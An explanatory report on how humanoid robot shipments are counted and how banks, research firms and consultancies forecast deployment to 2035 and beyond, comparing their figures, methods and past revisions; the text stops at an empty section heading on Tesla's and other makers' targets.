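# How reliable are long-range forecasts of humanoid robot deployment?

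## How many humanoid robots are in use now?

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with a human-like torso, arms and head. According to one widely quoted set of figures, makers had shipped a total of 55,000 to 60,000 humanoids by the end of September 2026, most of them to laboratories, classrooms and stages. Some other counts are much higher. Many companies, most of them Chinese, now sell humanoids to universities, event organisers, shops and factories. Banks, consultancies and robot makers forecast millions of humanoids by 2035, and some expect a billion or more by 2050 or 2060. If a forecast assumes a fixed growth rate and starts from a count that is twice too high, its final number will be twice too high as well.

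### Terms

Sources differ on whether a humanoid must have legs. According to *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026), the market research firm IDC counts machines in a human-like or semi-human form, typically with a torso, a head and two arms. Legs are not among these features, and IDC (2026) names wheeled humanoids among its fastest-growing categories. IDC's definition therefore includes both the S1, a two-armed robot on wheels from the Chinese firm Galbot, and the G1, a small walking robot from its competitor Unitree.

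Four other terms recur in the forecasts:

- Shipments are the robots that makers deliver to buyers in a given period, whatever the buyers then do with them. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, delivered about 5,100 humanoids in the calendar year 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). All of them are shipments, including any that never left the box.
- The installed base is the number of robots in existence and working order on a given date, or past shipments minus retirements. A university that buys ten humanoids in 2025 and five in 2026, and scraps three, has an installed base of twelve.
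- Productive deployment means robots doing paid work that a customer would otherwise pay people or other machines to do. An AgiBot robot that takes over a worker's task on an electronics production line qualifies. One that a company rents for a dance performance does not.
- The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage growth that leads from a starting number to an end number. IDC put 2025 shipments at about 18,000 and expects more than 750,000 in 2030, a forecast that appeared in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The rate is (750,000 / 18,000)^(1/5) − 1, or about 111% a year. At that rate shipments slightly more than double every year, passing 38,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 on the way.

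### Five counts for the first half of 2026

At least five organisations have published a humanoid robot total for January to June 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global gave the lowest, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026), another research firm, gave a somewhat higher total. IDC's was higher still and is summarised in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Two Chinese industry bodies gave much larger totals. ChinaTechNews (2026) quoted the one from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) covered the one from the Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

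| Who counted | Shipments, Jan–June 2026 | Coverage | Growth on a year earlier | AgiBot | Unitree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | world | 272% | about 8,400 | about 5,900 | TechRepublic |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | world | nearly 300% | about 9,700 | over 7,000 | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | world | 432% | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | Koetsier |
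| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers only | – | – | – | ChinaTechNews |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | China only | – | – | – | Tao and Zhang |

The growth rates differ more than the underlying numbers do. IDC's total and growth rate imply about 4,700 robots for the first half of 2025, and Counterpoint's imply about 5,500. Smart Analytics Global's own figure for that half-year is roughly 5,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Year-on-year rates also overstate the current pace of growth. IDC's figures imply about 13,300 shipments in the second half of 2025, so shipments in the first half of 2026 were up a little under 90% on the previous six months.

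### Why the counts differ

Much of the gap between the three research firms' totals comes from their counts for smaller makers. IDC has the highest total, yet it counts fewer robots from the two leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, combined (13,600) than Smart Analytics Global (14,300) or Counterpoint (16,700) does. Subtracting those two companies leaves about 4,800 robots from other makers in Smart Analytics Global's count, 5,300 in Counterpoint's and 11,400 in IDC's.

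The figures for 2025 also disagree. The research firm Omdia estimated world shipments at about 13,000, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech, as TechNode (2026) reported. That leaves some 2,600 for all other makers. The Alliance, whose breakdown CNMRA published, counted about 20,000 from Chinese firms alone. It listed over 2,000 from Leju, over 1,000 each from Galbot, Booster Robotics and Noetix, over 500 each from Engine AI and Robotera, and more than 2,000 from companies too small to name. The Alliance counted over 2,000 Leju robots for 2025, but Counterpoint Research estimated only 650 for the first half of 2026, when the whole market was about four times as large as a year before. Unless Leju's sales collapsed, the two organisations are not counting the same things.

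Size and shape matter too, though they probably explain less of the gap between the research firms. IDC calls a humanoid full-size if it is at least 1.5 metres tall (张, *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*). Counting only full-size machines would cut the 2025 total for AgiBot, the market leader, by three quarters, from roughly 5,200 to 1,300 (CGTN, 2026). But all three research firms must be including small models, because their totals for AgiBot and Unitree would not otherwise be possible. Wheels are a likelier source of disagreement. *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) lists full-sized, semi-sized and wheeled variants in AgiBot's own range, and a firm that makes only wheeled robots may be on one list and missing from another. Counterpoint Research includes wheeled robots but doesn't report them separately from legged ones.

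Another possible cause is the stage at which an organisation counts a robot. Orders run well ahead of deliveries. IDC estimated more than 35,000 cumulative orders by the end of 2025, Tarre reported, about twice that year's shipments. AgiBot said it had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its shipments for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come to about 14,900, and Counterpoint's third-quarter data, which the Russian agency ПРАЙМ covered in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), add roughly 4,600 more. AgiBot therefore seems to have few unsold robots, and counting robots produced instead of delivered would hardly change its total. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only external sales and leaves out robots for prototypes, pre-order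 trials and internal use, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

Figures differ even for a single large company. Unitree announced more than 5,500 humanoid shipments for 2025, while Omdia put the number at 4,200. Estimates of Unitree's deliveries in the first half of 2026 range from about 5,000 to over 7,000. IDC describes robotics market data as fragmented, with no standardised benchmark.

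The Committee of 100's total deserves the least weight because Tao and Zhang gave neither a method nor a list of companies for it, and because 40,000 Chinese robots in six months is more than Counterpoint found worldwide in nine months. The Alliance at least published a breakdown by maker for 2025, which outsiders can compare with company statements. For the first half of 2026, a reasonable range is 19,000 to 30,000 robots, with IDC's figure near the middle.

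### China's share

News reports have put China's share of the humanoid robot market in the first half of 2026 at 77.9%, 95% and 97%. The lowest figure is the share bought by Chinese customers, and the other two are the share supplied by Chinese vendors. TechNode wrote that China "shipped" over 19,000 robots, 77.9% of the world total, which sounds like Chinese manufacturers' share. Koetsier, using the same IDC data, reported that Chinese vendors supplied 95% of the robots and Chinese customers bought about 78%. Smart Analytics Global put the vendors' share above 97% and the customers' share above 85%.

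Exports account for most of the difference between the two shares. By IDC's numbers, China exported at least 4,000 humanoids in the half-year, about 18% of its output. By Smart Analytics Global's numbers, it exported about 12%. The Alliance's estimate for 2025 was higher, at about 30%, with North America and Europe as the largest destinations.

The American makers Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). The market looks less concentrated by revenue than by units. The top five companies by humanoid revenue from 2025 through mid-2026, all Chinese, took just over half of the world total, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says* (2026). By units, Counterpoint's top five had 86% in the first half of 2026. Cheap small robots probably account for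 part of that difference.

### The 2025 total and the latest quarter

Estimates for the whole of 2025 are about 13,000 (Omdia), 16,000 (Counterpoint), 18,000 (IDC) and 20,000 for Chinese makers alone (the Alliance). IDC's is the best single figure, because it lies between the other two firms' estimates and the Alliance's, and IDC says what it counts as a humanoid. Omdia's looks too low, because its original estimate for Unitree was 1,300 below the company's own number, which Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) repeated after Unitree's stock market listing. By June, Fortune was citing Omdia for more than 5,000 Unitree robots, but the world total was still "more than 13,000". Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* refers to installations, but the firm seems to mean shipments, since its later growth rates for shipments start from the same 16,000.

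The newest figures, from Counterpoint, show that makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of about 11,000 per quarter in the first half of the year. That brought the nine-month total to more than 38,000. ПРАЙМ listed the third-quarter shares as 28.8% for AgiBot, 26.1% for Unitree, 19.8% for UBTech, 5.3% for Booster Robotics and 5% for Galbot. AgiBot's share amounts to slightly fewer robots than it shipped in an average quarter earlier in the year. UBTech shipped about 3,200 robots, compared with about 1,000 in the entire first half, which accounts for roughly half of the market's increase. Most of the growth came from retail, theme parks and public venues, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

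### From shipments to working robots

Counterpoint's totals for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 robots. Earlier shipments were small, as IDC's growth rate of 508% for 2025 implies only about 3,000 in 2024. If all these robots were still in use, the installed base at the end of September 2026 would be about 57,000. Some have surely been retired, but none of these organisations gives a figure, so 57,000 is close to a maximum on Counterpoint's count.

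Far fewer humanoids are in productive use. According to IDC figures cited in Koetsier, about 69% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, where people record training data for robots, down from 83.8% a year earlier. The remaining 31% comes to about 7,700 robots. Counterpoint Research's breakdown gives a similar total of about 8,000, with 13% of shipments going to manufacturing, 5% to warehousing and logistics, and about 19% to service and guidance.

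Smart Analytics Global disagrees sharply, putting more than 70% of shipments in "industrial and commercial" uses. TechRepublic does not define "commercial". If the word includes robots that businesses hire to perform or greet customers, the figures conflict much less. Some uses are hard to classify as either service or entertainment, such as the AgiBot robot that Global Times photographed demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai.

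IDC's proportions and shipment totals imply that about 10,700 humanoids, a quarter of those shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026, went to buyers who might put them to productive work. Fewer were actually doing such work by mid-2026. In August, Counterpoint Research still described many service and industrial projects as pilots that would expand later in the year. It also called shops, including unstaffed pharmacies, "vital data training grounds", though a robot in such a shop may serve customers while it collects data. Shipment figures also don't measure hours worked, so a humanoid that runs two shifts a day in a warehouse counts the same as one that is switched off.

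## What do the long-range forecasts say, and how are they made?

Forecasts of humanoid shipments in 2035 range from about 700,000 to 30 million a year. The best-known longer-range forecasts are one billion robots in use in 2050 and three billion in 2060. Forecasters commonly count the jobs or households that a robot might serve, then multiply by the share they assume robots will take by a given date. They roughly agree on what a humanoid will cost in 2035 but disagree about how many customers will have a use for one.

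### The current forecasts

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) gives the bank's best-known forecast, more than 1 billion robots in use by 2050. The bank forecasts about 13 million for 2035. Its forecast of yearly shipments covers only China, as China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026) reported. In November 2026, the bank expected the first commercial use, in selected tasks, in 2027 and thought widespread adoption was still some distance away, according to webindia123's *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (2026).

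Bank of America's forecast extends the furthest, to 2060. In *Physical AI, part 2*, its analysts Huskey and Cook (2026) wrote that the number of humanoids in operation "could reach" three billion by then. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the same forecast in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, a headline that omits the "could", and added the bank's shipment figures.

Goldman Sachs sharply raised its shipment forecasts in August 2026, according to 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. It kept its 2035 figure in a later study of Chinese robot makers, summarised in 东方财富网's *高盛：具身智能行业或在2030—2035年迎商业化拐点* (2026). The bank expects trials in factories and businesses from 2027 to 2029 and large-scale sales only after that. Its older forecast still circulates. In June, Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) projected that Korean supply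 chains would contribute to 412,000 robots in 2035, or 30% of world production, which implies a world total of only about 1.4 million.

Barclays forecasts only revenue, according to Quinn's *"Physical AI" Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035*. The market research firms Interact Analysis and Berg Insight have published shipment forecasts, reported respectively in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) and by I-Connect007. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Roland Berger, gives a baseline and an optimistic scenario.

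| Forecaster | Yearly shipments | Robots in use | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 446,000 in 2030 (China only) | 13 million in 2035; over 1 billion in 2050 | $15 billion in 2030 (China only); $5 trillion in 2050 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million in 2030 | 3 billion in 2060 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 890,000 in 2030; 6.5 million in 2035 | – | $138 billion in 2035 |
| Barclays | – | – | $40 billion to $200 billion in 2035 |
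| Interact Analysis | over 700,000 in 2035 | – | $15 billion in 2035 |
| Berg Insight | 26 million in 2040 | – | $554 billion in 2040 |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 1 million in 2030; 10 million in 2035; 100 million in 2050 | – | $300 billion in 2035; $2 trillion in 2050 |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 3 million in 2030; 30 million in 2035; 200 million in 2050 | – | $750 billion in 2035; $4 trillion in 2050 |

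Some press reports have mistakenly given Morgan Stanley's 2050 figures, a billion robots and $5 trillion, as forecasts for 2035. This makes the bank's 2035 forecast appear nearly 80 times higher than it is. Adam Jonas, the analyst Morgan Stanley quotes on the forecast, expects adoption to be "relatively slow until the mid-2030s". The bank also defines the $5 trillion inconsistently, including supply chains, repair and maintenance in one place and adding them on top in another.

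### The spread for 2035

Converting the 2035 forecasts into yearly shipments makes them easier to compare. Goldman, Interact Analysis and Roland Berger already use that unit, and the others need an assumption:

- Morgan Stanley's 13 million robots in use would be several years' worth of shipments. If a robot lasts five years and shipments grow as fast as Goldman expects between 2030 and 2035, about 5 million of them would ship in 2035 itself.
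- Barclays' revenue range becomes a number of robots when divided by a price. Goldman's figures imply an average of about $21,300.
- Berg Insight's forecast is for 2040. A constant growth rate would put 2035 at about 2.2 million. (I-Connect007 gives 2026 as the starting year, but the published growth rate only fits a start in 2025.) If growth is faster in the early years than in the later ones, the 2035 figure would be higher.

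| Forecast | Approximate shipments in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | 0.7 million |
| Barclays, low | 1.9 million |
| Berg Insight | 2.2 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 5 million |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.5 million |
| Barclays, high | 9.4 million |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 10 million |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 30 million |

The highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest, and still about 14 times without the optimistic scenarios. Differences in price explain almost none of this gap. Interact Analysis's revenue and shipments imply an average price of about $21,400, almost the same as Goldman's, yet Goldman expects nine times as many robots. Roland Berger's average prices are only a little higher, at $30,000 in the baseline and $25,000 in the optimistic scenario.

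The forecasts for 2030 look closer together. Goldman, Bank of America and Roland Berger (in its baseline case) all forecast between 890,000 and 1.2 million robots, and IDC forecasts more than 750,000. But Interact Analysis expects only about 700,000 in 2035, so its forecasts must be far lower throughout. It places the turning point for commercial use in 2032.

Roland Berger's baseline is about twice Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2035 but lower for 2050. If robots last five years, Roland Berger's baseline shipments, which rise to 100 million a year, would put roughly 400 million robots in use in 2050, compared with Morgan Stanley's one billion. If robots last ten years, Roland Berger's total would be about 640 million.

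### How a job count becomes a forecast

*Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs study (Du and Isayama, 2024), contains the clearest published example of the method, a sensitivity test covering five kinds of work: disaster rescue, nuclear reactor maintenance, coal mining, hazardous chemicals and car manufacturing. Goldman has since replaced the study's forecasts, but the arithmetic still illustrates the approach. The test gives only the number of robots, so the last two steps below use other figures from the study to convert that number into yearly sales.

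1. Count the jobs. Du and Isayama don't show this number, but their results imply about 22.9 million workers if one robot replaces one person. About 10.3 million of them mine coal and 8.7 million make cars.
2. Assume a share. Du and Isayama tried 5%, 10% and 15%. At 10%, the five fields would use about 2.29 million robots.
3. Convert robots in use into yearly sales. Du and Isayama assumed that a robot lasts five years, so keeping 2.29 million at work takes about 459,000 new robots a year.
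4. Assume a price. The study's 2035 forecast of $38 billion from 1.4 million robots implies about $27,000 each. Yearly revenue would then be about $12.4 billion.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters. Prices of $20,000 to $30,000, Roland Berger's range for a full-size robot in 2035, give revenue of $9 billion to $14 billion. Shares of 5% to 15% give $6 billion to $19 billion. A robot life of three years instead of five raises sales by two thirds, because customers replace their robots sooner. In their payback analysis, Du and Isayama assumed that a robot does twice as much as a human worker. The same assumption here would halve the number of robots.

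The choice of jobs to count has the largest effect. Coal miners make up 45% of the workers in the example, so leaving them out would cut the result almost in half. Adding occupations can change the result far more. Even if robots took every job in the five fields, there would be only 23 million of them. Morgan Stanley expects about 930 million humanoids in industrial and commercial work by 2050, which would take at least 40 times as many jobs, unless several robots replace one worker. A forecaster who assumes that robots will soon handle most simple, repetitive work therefore gets a far higher number than one who counts only dangerous jobs and car plants, even if both assume the same price.

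The number of robots that an industry could use is different from the number that it would buy each year. Du and Isayama wrote that their forecast of 1.4 million shipments in 2035 would cover 10% to 15% of the jobs in the test. But those shares correspond to a total of 2.3 million to 3.4 million robots, which makers could supply in about two and a half years at that rate. If shipments stayed at 1.4 million a year and each robot lasted five years, 7 million would be in use, enough for nearly a third of the jobs. On the same assumption, Goldman's current forecast of 6.5 million a year would put more than 32 million robots in use, more than enough for all the jobs in the test. The newer forecast would therefore require robots to do other work too, and Goldman now expects warehouses to be the main early market, followed by car factories.

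### Homes and scenarios

For homes, forecasters can count households instead of jobs. Morgan Stanley assumes that 3% of US households earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year will have a humanoid in 2050, rising with income to 33% of those earning above $200,000. The average across all US households is about 10%, or 15 million robots at one per household. Worldwide, the bank expects 80 million humanoids in homes.

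Bank of America expects three billion robots by 2060, with 62% of them (about 1.9 billion) in homes. The remaining 1.1 billion or so is not much more than the 930 million that Morgan Stanley expects outside homes by 2050. Household robots therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two banks' totals. Ten more years of growth could explain some of that difference, but Bank of America's household figure is 23 times Morgan Stanley's.

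Roland Berger says it based its estimates on the costs and returns of a single robot, expected demand, and comparisons with how supply chains grew in other industries. The published scenarios are round numbers of robots multiplied by an average price of $30,000 to $40,000 in 2030 and $20,000 from 2040 onwards.

Roland Berger's optimistic revenue figure for 2035, $750 billion, doesn't fit its own price ranges. A breakdown of parts costs implies that half of the 30 million robots would be full-size models, priced at $20,000 to $30,000, and half would be small ones, priced at $8,000 to $10,000. Sales would then total $420 billion to $600 billion. The $750 billion figure matches sales of 30 million robots at $25,000 each, the middle of the range for full-size models. Unless it includes other revenue, it is too high by at least $150 billion.

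### Possible markets and expected sales

A total addressable market is the revenue that a product would earn if everyone who could use it bought it. A sales forecast should be lower, because some potential customers will choose another machine, keep their workers or wait. Makers may also be unable to build enough robots. Readers can't infer from the size of a possible market when, or whether, sales will reach it.

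Goldman Sachs's first study of humanoid robots gave two market estimates, one about 25 times the other. The lower estimate was at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years, enough to fill 4% of the US manufacturing labour shortage by 2030 and meet 2% of world demand for elderly care by 2035. The higher estimate, a "blue-sky" scenario of up to $154 billion by 2035, assumed that makers would find uses for the robots and completely overcome the obstacles of design, technology, cost and public acceptance.

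Forecasters don't always distinguish between an addressable market and expected sales. Goldman Sachs (2024) called its $38 billion figure for 2035 a "total addressable market", but derived it from expected shipments of 1.4 million robots. A reader who took the label literally would expect actual sales to be lower than $38 billion.

Competition from other machines is a particularly large deduction. Roland Berger notes that automated vehicles and camera-guided robots can already do many of the simplest tasks proposed for humanoids, such as moving boxes and picking parts from shelves. It writes that companies often use humanoids for these tasks to develop the technology with a robot maker rather than to save money. A count of everyone who now moves boxes would include the jobs that these other machines can do.

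### The case for high forecasts

The forecasters' main argument is that many countries will run short of workers. Roland Berger's figures, based on United Nations data, show the working-age population falling by 24% in China and 18% in the European Union between 2025 and 2050. Bank of America also cites rising wages and high staff turnover. Its analysts argue that humanoids will make economic sense before they fully match human ability, because an employer who can't fill a job has no better worker available.

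Ageing supports demand much more in some countries than in others. By Roland Berger's figures, China would lose about 240 million people of working age by 2050. Morgan Stanley expects 302 million humanoids there, which exceeds that loss. It also expects 78 million in the United States, where the working-age population is projected to grow by 4%, compared with 13% in India and 73% in Nigeria. A world total of a billion therefore requires robots that are cheaper than available workers, as well as robots that fill vacancies.

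The second argument is that costs are falling. Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to cost less than $17,000 in 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. In 2024, Du and Isayama reported that manufacturing costs had fallen by about 40% in a year, rather than the 15% to 20% they had expected.

Better AI could matter more, because it could increase the number of jobs humanoids can do. Du and Isayama wrote that AI progress had surprised them the most. They pointed to systems that turn a command and a camera image into a movement without engineers writing rules for each task. A factory robot that needs new programming for every product isn't much use where products change often. If a humanoid could learn new tasks quickly, forecasters could reasonably include many more jobs in their estimates.

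Goldman Sachs describes a cycle in which deploying more robots produces more training data, which makes the robots more useful. It also reports that training data are scarce and that current AI models fall short of humans on simple tasks. The cycle can therefore start only if customers accept robots that are not yet very capable.

About 40% of executives in a Goldman survey expected general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years, 龙 reported. Survey answers are weaker evidence of demand than orders, and a general-purpose robot need not be a humanoid. The current mix of buyers is also some reason for caution. Bank of America cited a Counterpoint projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories would take 72% of humanoid installations in 2027, but Counterpoint counted about 18% of shipments going to manufacturing and warehousing in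 the first half of 2026.

### Who makes the forecasts

Banks have a financial interest in the companies that would benefit from a humanoid boom. Goldman warned readers of the Du and Isayama study that it does, or seeks to do, business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. It bases its analysts' pay partly on the firm's profits, including investment banking revenue, although Du certified that none of the pay depended on the specific views in the study. Across all industries, Goldman rated 48% of the companies it covered as "Buy" and 16% as "Sell". In the previous year, it had provided investment banking services to 62% of the "Buy" companies and 44% of the "Sell" companies.

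Banks can also use their forecasts in investment advice. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China in June 2026, it also raised its target price for shares in Leaderdrive, a maker of precision robot parts, according to China Money Network. Goldman's August forecast came with a list of companies that stood to gain.

Roland Berger sells advice to manufacturers, and in its study it advises industrial equipment companies to treat humanoids as "a core strategic market rather than a side bet". The study also includes findings that could put clients off, such as that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use.

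None of this proves that a particular number is too high. The research firms sell reports on humanoids, so they also depend on interest in them, but one of these firms, Interact Analysis, has published the lowest 2035 forecast of the group. It attributes current demand to subsidies, partnerships and small deployments. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, it also thinks humanoids are not yet working commercially at scale.

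## How accurate have humanoid forecasts been so far?

Analysts have recently underestimated humanoid shipments, at least for China, and overestimated how soon the robots would pay for themselves in factories. Tesla has built far fewer robots than it planned, while the largest Chinese makers have grown about as fast as they said they would. These results come from a small market over about three years. Forecasts for 2030 and later remain untested, but the size of past revisions gives some idea of how uncertain those forecasts are.

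### Goldman Sachs's revisions

Goldman published its first humanoid forecast in November 2022, soon after Tesla showed a prototype of its Optimus robot (Electrek, *Tesla Bot-like humanoid robots could be a $150 billion business*). The bank has since raised its 2035 figures twice.

| | November 2022 | January 2024 | August to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments in 2030 | – | 256,000 | 890,000 |
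| Shipments in 2035 | about 0.3 million (implied) | 1.4 million | 6.5 million |
| Revenue in 2035 | at least $6 billion | $38 billion | $138 billion |
| Factory use | viable between 2025 and 2028 | viable between 2024 and 2027 | trials 2027–2029, large scale 2030–2035 |

The 2022 shipment figure is inferred from the size of the 2024 increase, and the $6 billion figure was originally for a date 10 to 15 years ahead. Goldman's current revenue forecast is about 90% of its 2022 "blue-sky" figure of $154 billion, but the forecast date for factory use has moved later.

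In 2024, Du and Isayama attributed the increase to faster AI progress, cheaper parts and growing investment. They also expanded the forecast to include low- and mid-specification robots as well as expensive ones, after China's industry ministry had made humanoids a strategic priority. Some of the increase therefore came from a broader definition of the market.

Goldman's forecast rose abruptly in August 2026. On 11 August, 李's *高盛：AI下一主线从算力转向人形机器人* reported that the bank expected shipments of 76,000 in 2027 and 502,000 in 2032. The 2032 figure almost exactly matches the bank's January 2024 forecast, assuming shipments grow at a constant rate from 2030 to 2035. Later that month, a report by Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies for the bank, raised the forecast for every year. The same calculation with Sheridan's figures gives about 2 million robots in 2032, four times as many.

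Recent sales explain only a small part of this increase. According to 龙, Sheridan raised the 2026 forecast from 51,000 to 75,000. If Goldman had kept its old growth rate of about 44% a year, the higher starting point would have lifted the 2035 forecast from 1.4 million to about 2.1 million. The other 4.4 million robots come from raising the growth rate to about 64%. Sheridan mainly cites Amazon and Walmart as sources of early warehouse demand. Amazon already uses more than a million robots, but that shows demand for automation in general, not for humanoids specifically.

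The new forecast also relies heavily on companies outside China. Goldman expects Chinese makers to ship about 3.33 million humanoids in 2035, just over half of the world total, according to 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026). Other makers would have to ship more than 3 million, but in the first half of 2026 they supplied about 5% of the market, or some 1,250 robots by IDC's count.

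### Morgan Stanley's revisions

Morgan Stanley's long-range forecast has changed less than it seems. In June 2024, the bank predicted that the United States would have 40,000 humanoids in use by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. Its later forecast of a billion is a world total that includes 78 million robots in the United States, so the American figure rose by about a quarter. A CNBC article that EMEA Tribune republished gives the 2024 numbers but omits that they cover only the United States, so a reader who compared them with the billion would think the bank had raised its estimate sixteenfold.

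The bank's forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 changed much more. It began the year at 14,000, doubled to 28,000 and then rose to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. Sheng Zhong, an analyst at the bank, attributed the June increase to commercial verification, government policy and information from suppliers. Policy is hard to predict from wages and robot prices. The Chinese government has told local authorities to subsidise robotics start-ups with land and offices, and has told banks to lend to them on favourable terms.

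A low starting count may also have contributed to the error. Morgan Stanley's January forecast of 14,000 was below IDC's estimate of 18,000 shipments worldwide in 2025, nearly all of them Chinese, and only slightly above Omdia's 13,000. Morgan Stanley counts only external sales, so its numbers should be somewhat lower than IDC's. Even so, it predicted little or no growth for a market that then more than doubled.

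An error of this size matters for later years. The bank's forecast of 446,000 robots in 2030 requires growth of about 73% a year from 50,000 in 2026. Starting from 14,000, the same growth would lead to only 125,000. Even the bank's forecast, worth $15 billion, is far below an official Chinese estimate from 2023, which Drives & Controls reported as 870 billion yuan (about $120 billion) by 2030.

### What the revisions say about uncertainty

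Goldman more than quadrupled its 2035 shipment forecast in 2024 and again in 2026. Another revision of that size would either raise it to 30 million or return it to 1.4 million. This is a crude estimate of the margin of error, but the range is similar to the spread among forecasters' current figures for 2035.

Goldman's January 2024 scenarios were too narrow to include its current main forecast. The optimistic case had shipments reaching 1 million in 2031, and the pessimistic case was a two-year delay in the mass production of advanced robots. The bank's main forecast now implies about 1.3 million shipments in 2031. Du and Isayama did acknowledge that investors disagreed widely, with some expecting as many as 200 million robots eventually and others thinking humanoids would never work.

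Goldman's two upward revisions don't imply that the next one will also be upward. If forecasters make full use of what they know, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. The increases could mean that Goldman was too cautious at first and is still catching up, or that it has become more optimistic along with investors. Two revisions are too few to tell which, and neither came after a test of the 2035 figure itself.

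### Shipment forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Goldman's forecast of 20,000 shipments in 2025 was close to the bank's own January 2026 estimate of 15,000 to 20,000, according to Wall Street Insights' *Goldman Sachs' research on humanoid robots in China* (2026). The forecast was 11% above IDC's later count and about 54% above Omdia's, so its accuracy depends on whose count is right. Wall Street Insights gave no date for the forecast, which matters because one made in late 2025 would have been much easier to get right than one made in early 2024.

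Goldman analyst Du also got the direction of the market right for 2026. Invezz's *Humanoid robot orders to explode in 2026* (2025) reported Du's November 2025 prediction of explosive growth in orders the following year. Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of 2026 is more than 38,000, already well over twice its total for 2025.

Morgan Stanley's January forecast for China was 14,000 robots for the full year, but IDC counted more than 19,000 sold to Chinese customers by the end of June. Sales probably passed the bank's second forecast, 28,000, by the end of September. If Chinese customers were still buying 78% of the world total, they had bought about 30,000 by then. The bank's latest forecast of 50,000 is within reach, particularly if it includes exports.

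Goldman raised its 2026 forecast from 51,000 humanoids to 75,000, but the old forecast may turn out to be more accurate. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship about 37,000 humanoids in the fourth quarter to reach 75,000, more than twice as many as in the third. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000. If they grow by 45%, as third-quarter shipments did over the quarterly average for the first half, the total will be about 62,000.

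### Factory use and payback

Payback time is how long a robot must work before its savings equal its full cost. In early 2024, Goldman's analysts suggested that humanoids could reach a two-year payback time as early as 2025 or 2026, according to Drives & Controls. That was probably too early for most buyers. In August 2026, 李 reported Goldman's view that robots in factories and logistics were still mostly in proof-of-concept projects, some way from large-scale commercial use. A few sites may have reached a two-year payback, but it can't have been common if most installations were still trials.

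Goldman Sachs' *Humanoid Robots* set several conditions for a two-year payback. Robot costs had to fall at a certain yearly rate, and at first they fell faster. The robots also needed to work for up to 20 hours on one battery charge, or four to five hours with a one-hour fast charge, and to have better movement, sensing and training. At the time of the report, humanoids could work for only an hour or two before recharging.

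Goldman's 2024 payback calculation used a robot with double a human worker's output. By January 2026, UBTech had told Goldman that companies would buy robots for sorting and logistics once they reached about half of a worker's output, Wall Street Insights reported. At that level, a robot working ten hours a day would pay for itself in about two years, and customers with severe labour shortages would accept three. These figures are conditions for a sale and don't show how many robots already meet them.

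Goldman originally forecast that humanoids would become viable in factories between 2025 and 2028, and that period has not ended. In 2024, Goldman moved the forecast a year earlier, which looks like a mistake because the bank now expects validation to continue until 2029. In 2022, its analysts had also cited the precedent of collaborative robots, which work beside people without a safety cage and took about seven to ten years to go from the first commercial models to batch sales. No maker had successfully commercialised a humanoid by then, so a similar delay would put batch sales to factories in 2029 at the earliest.

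### Tesla's and other makers' targets

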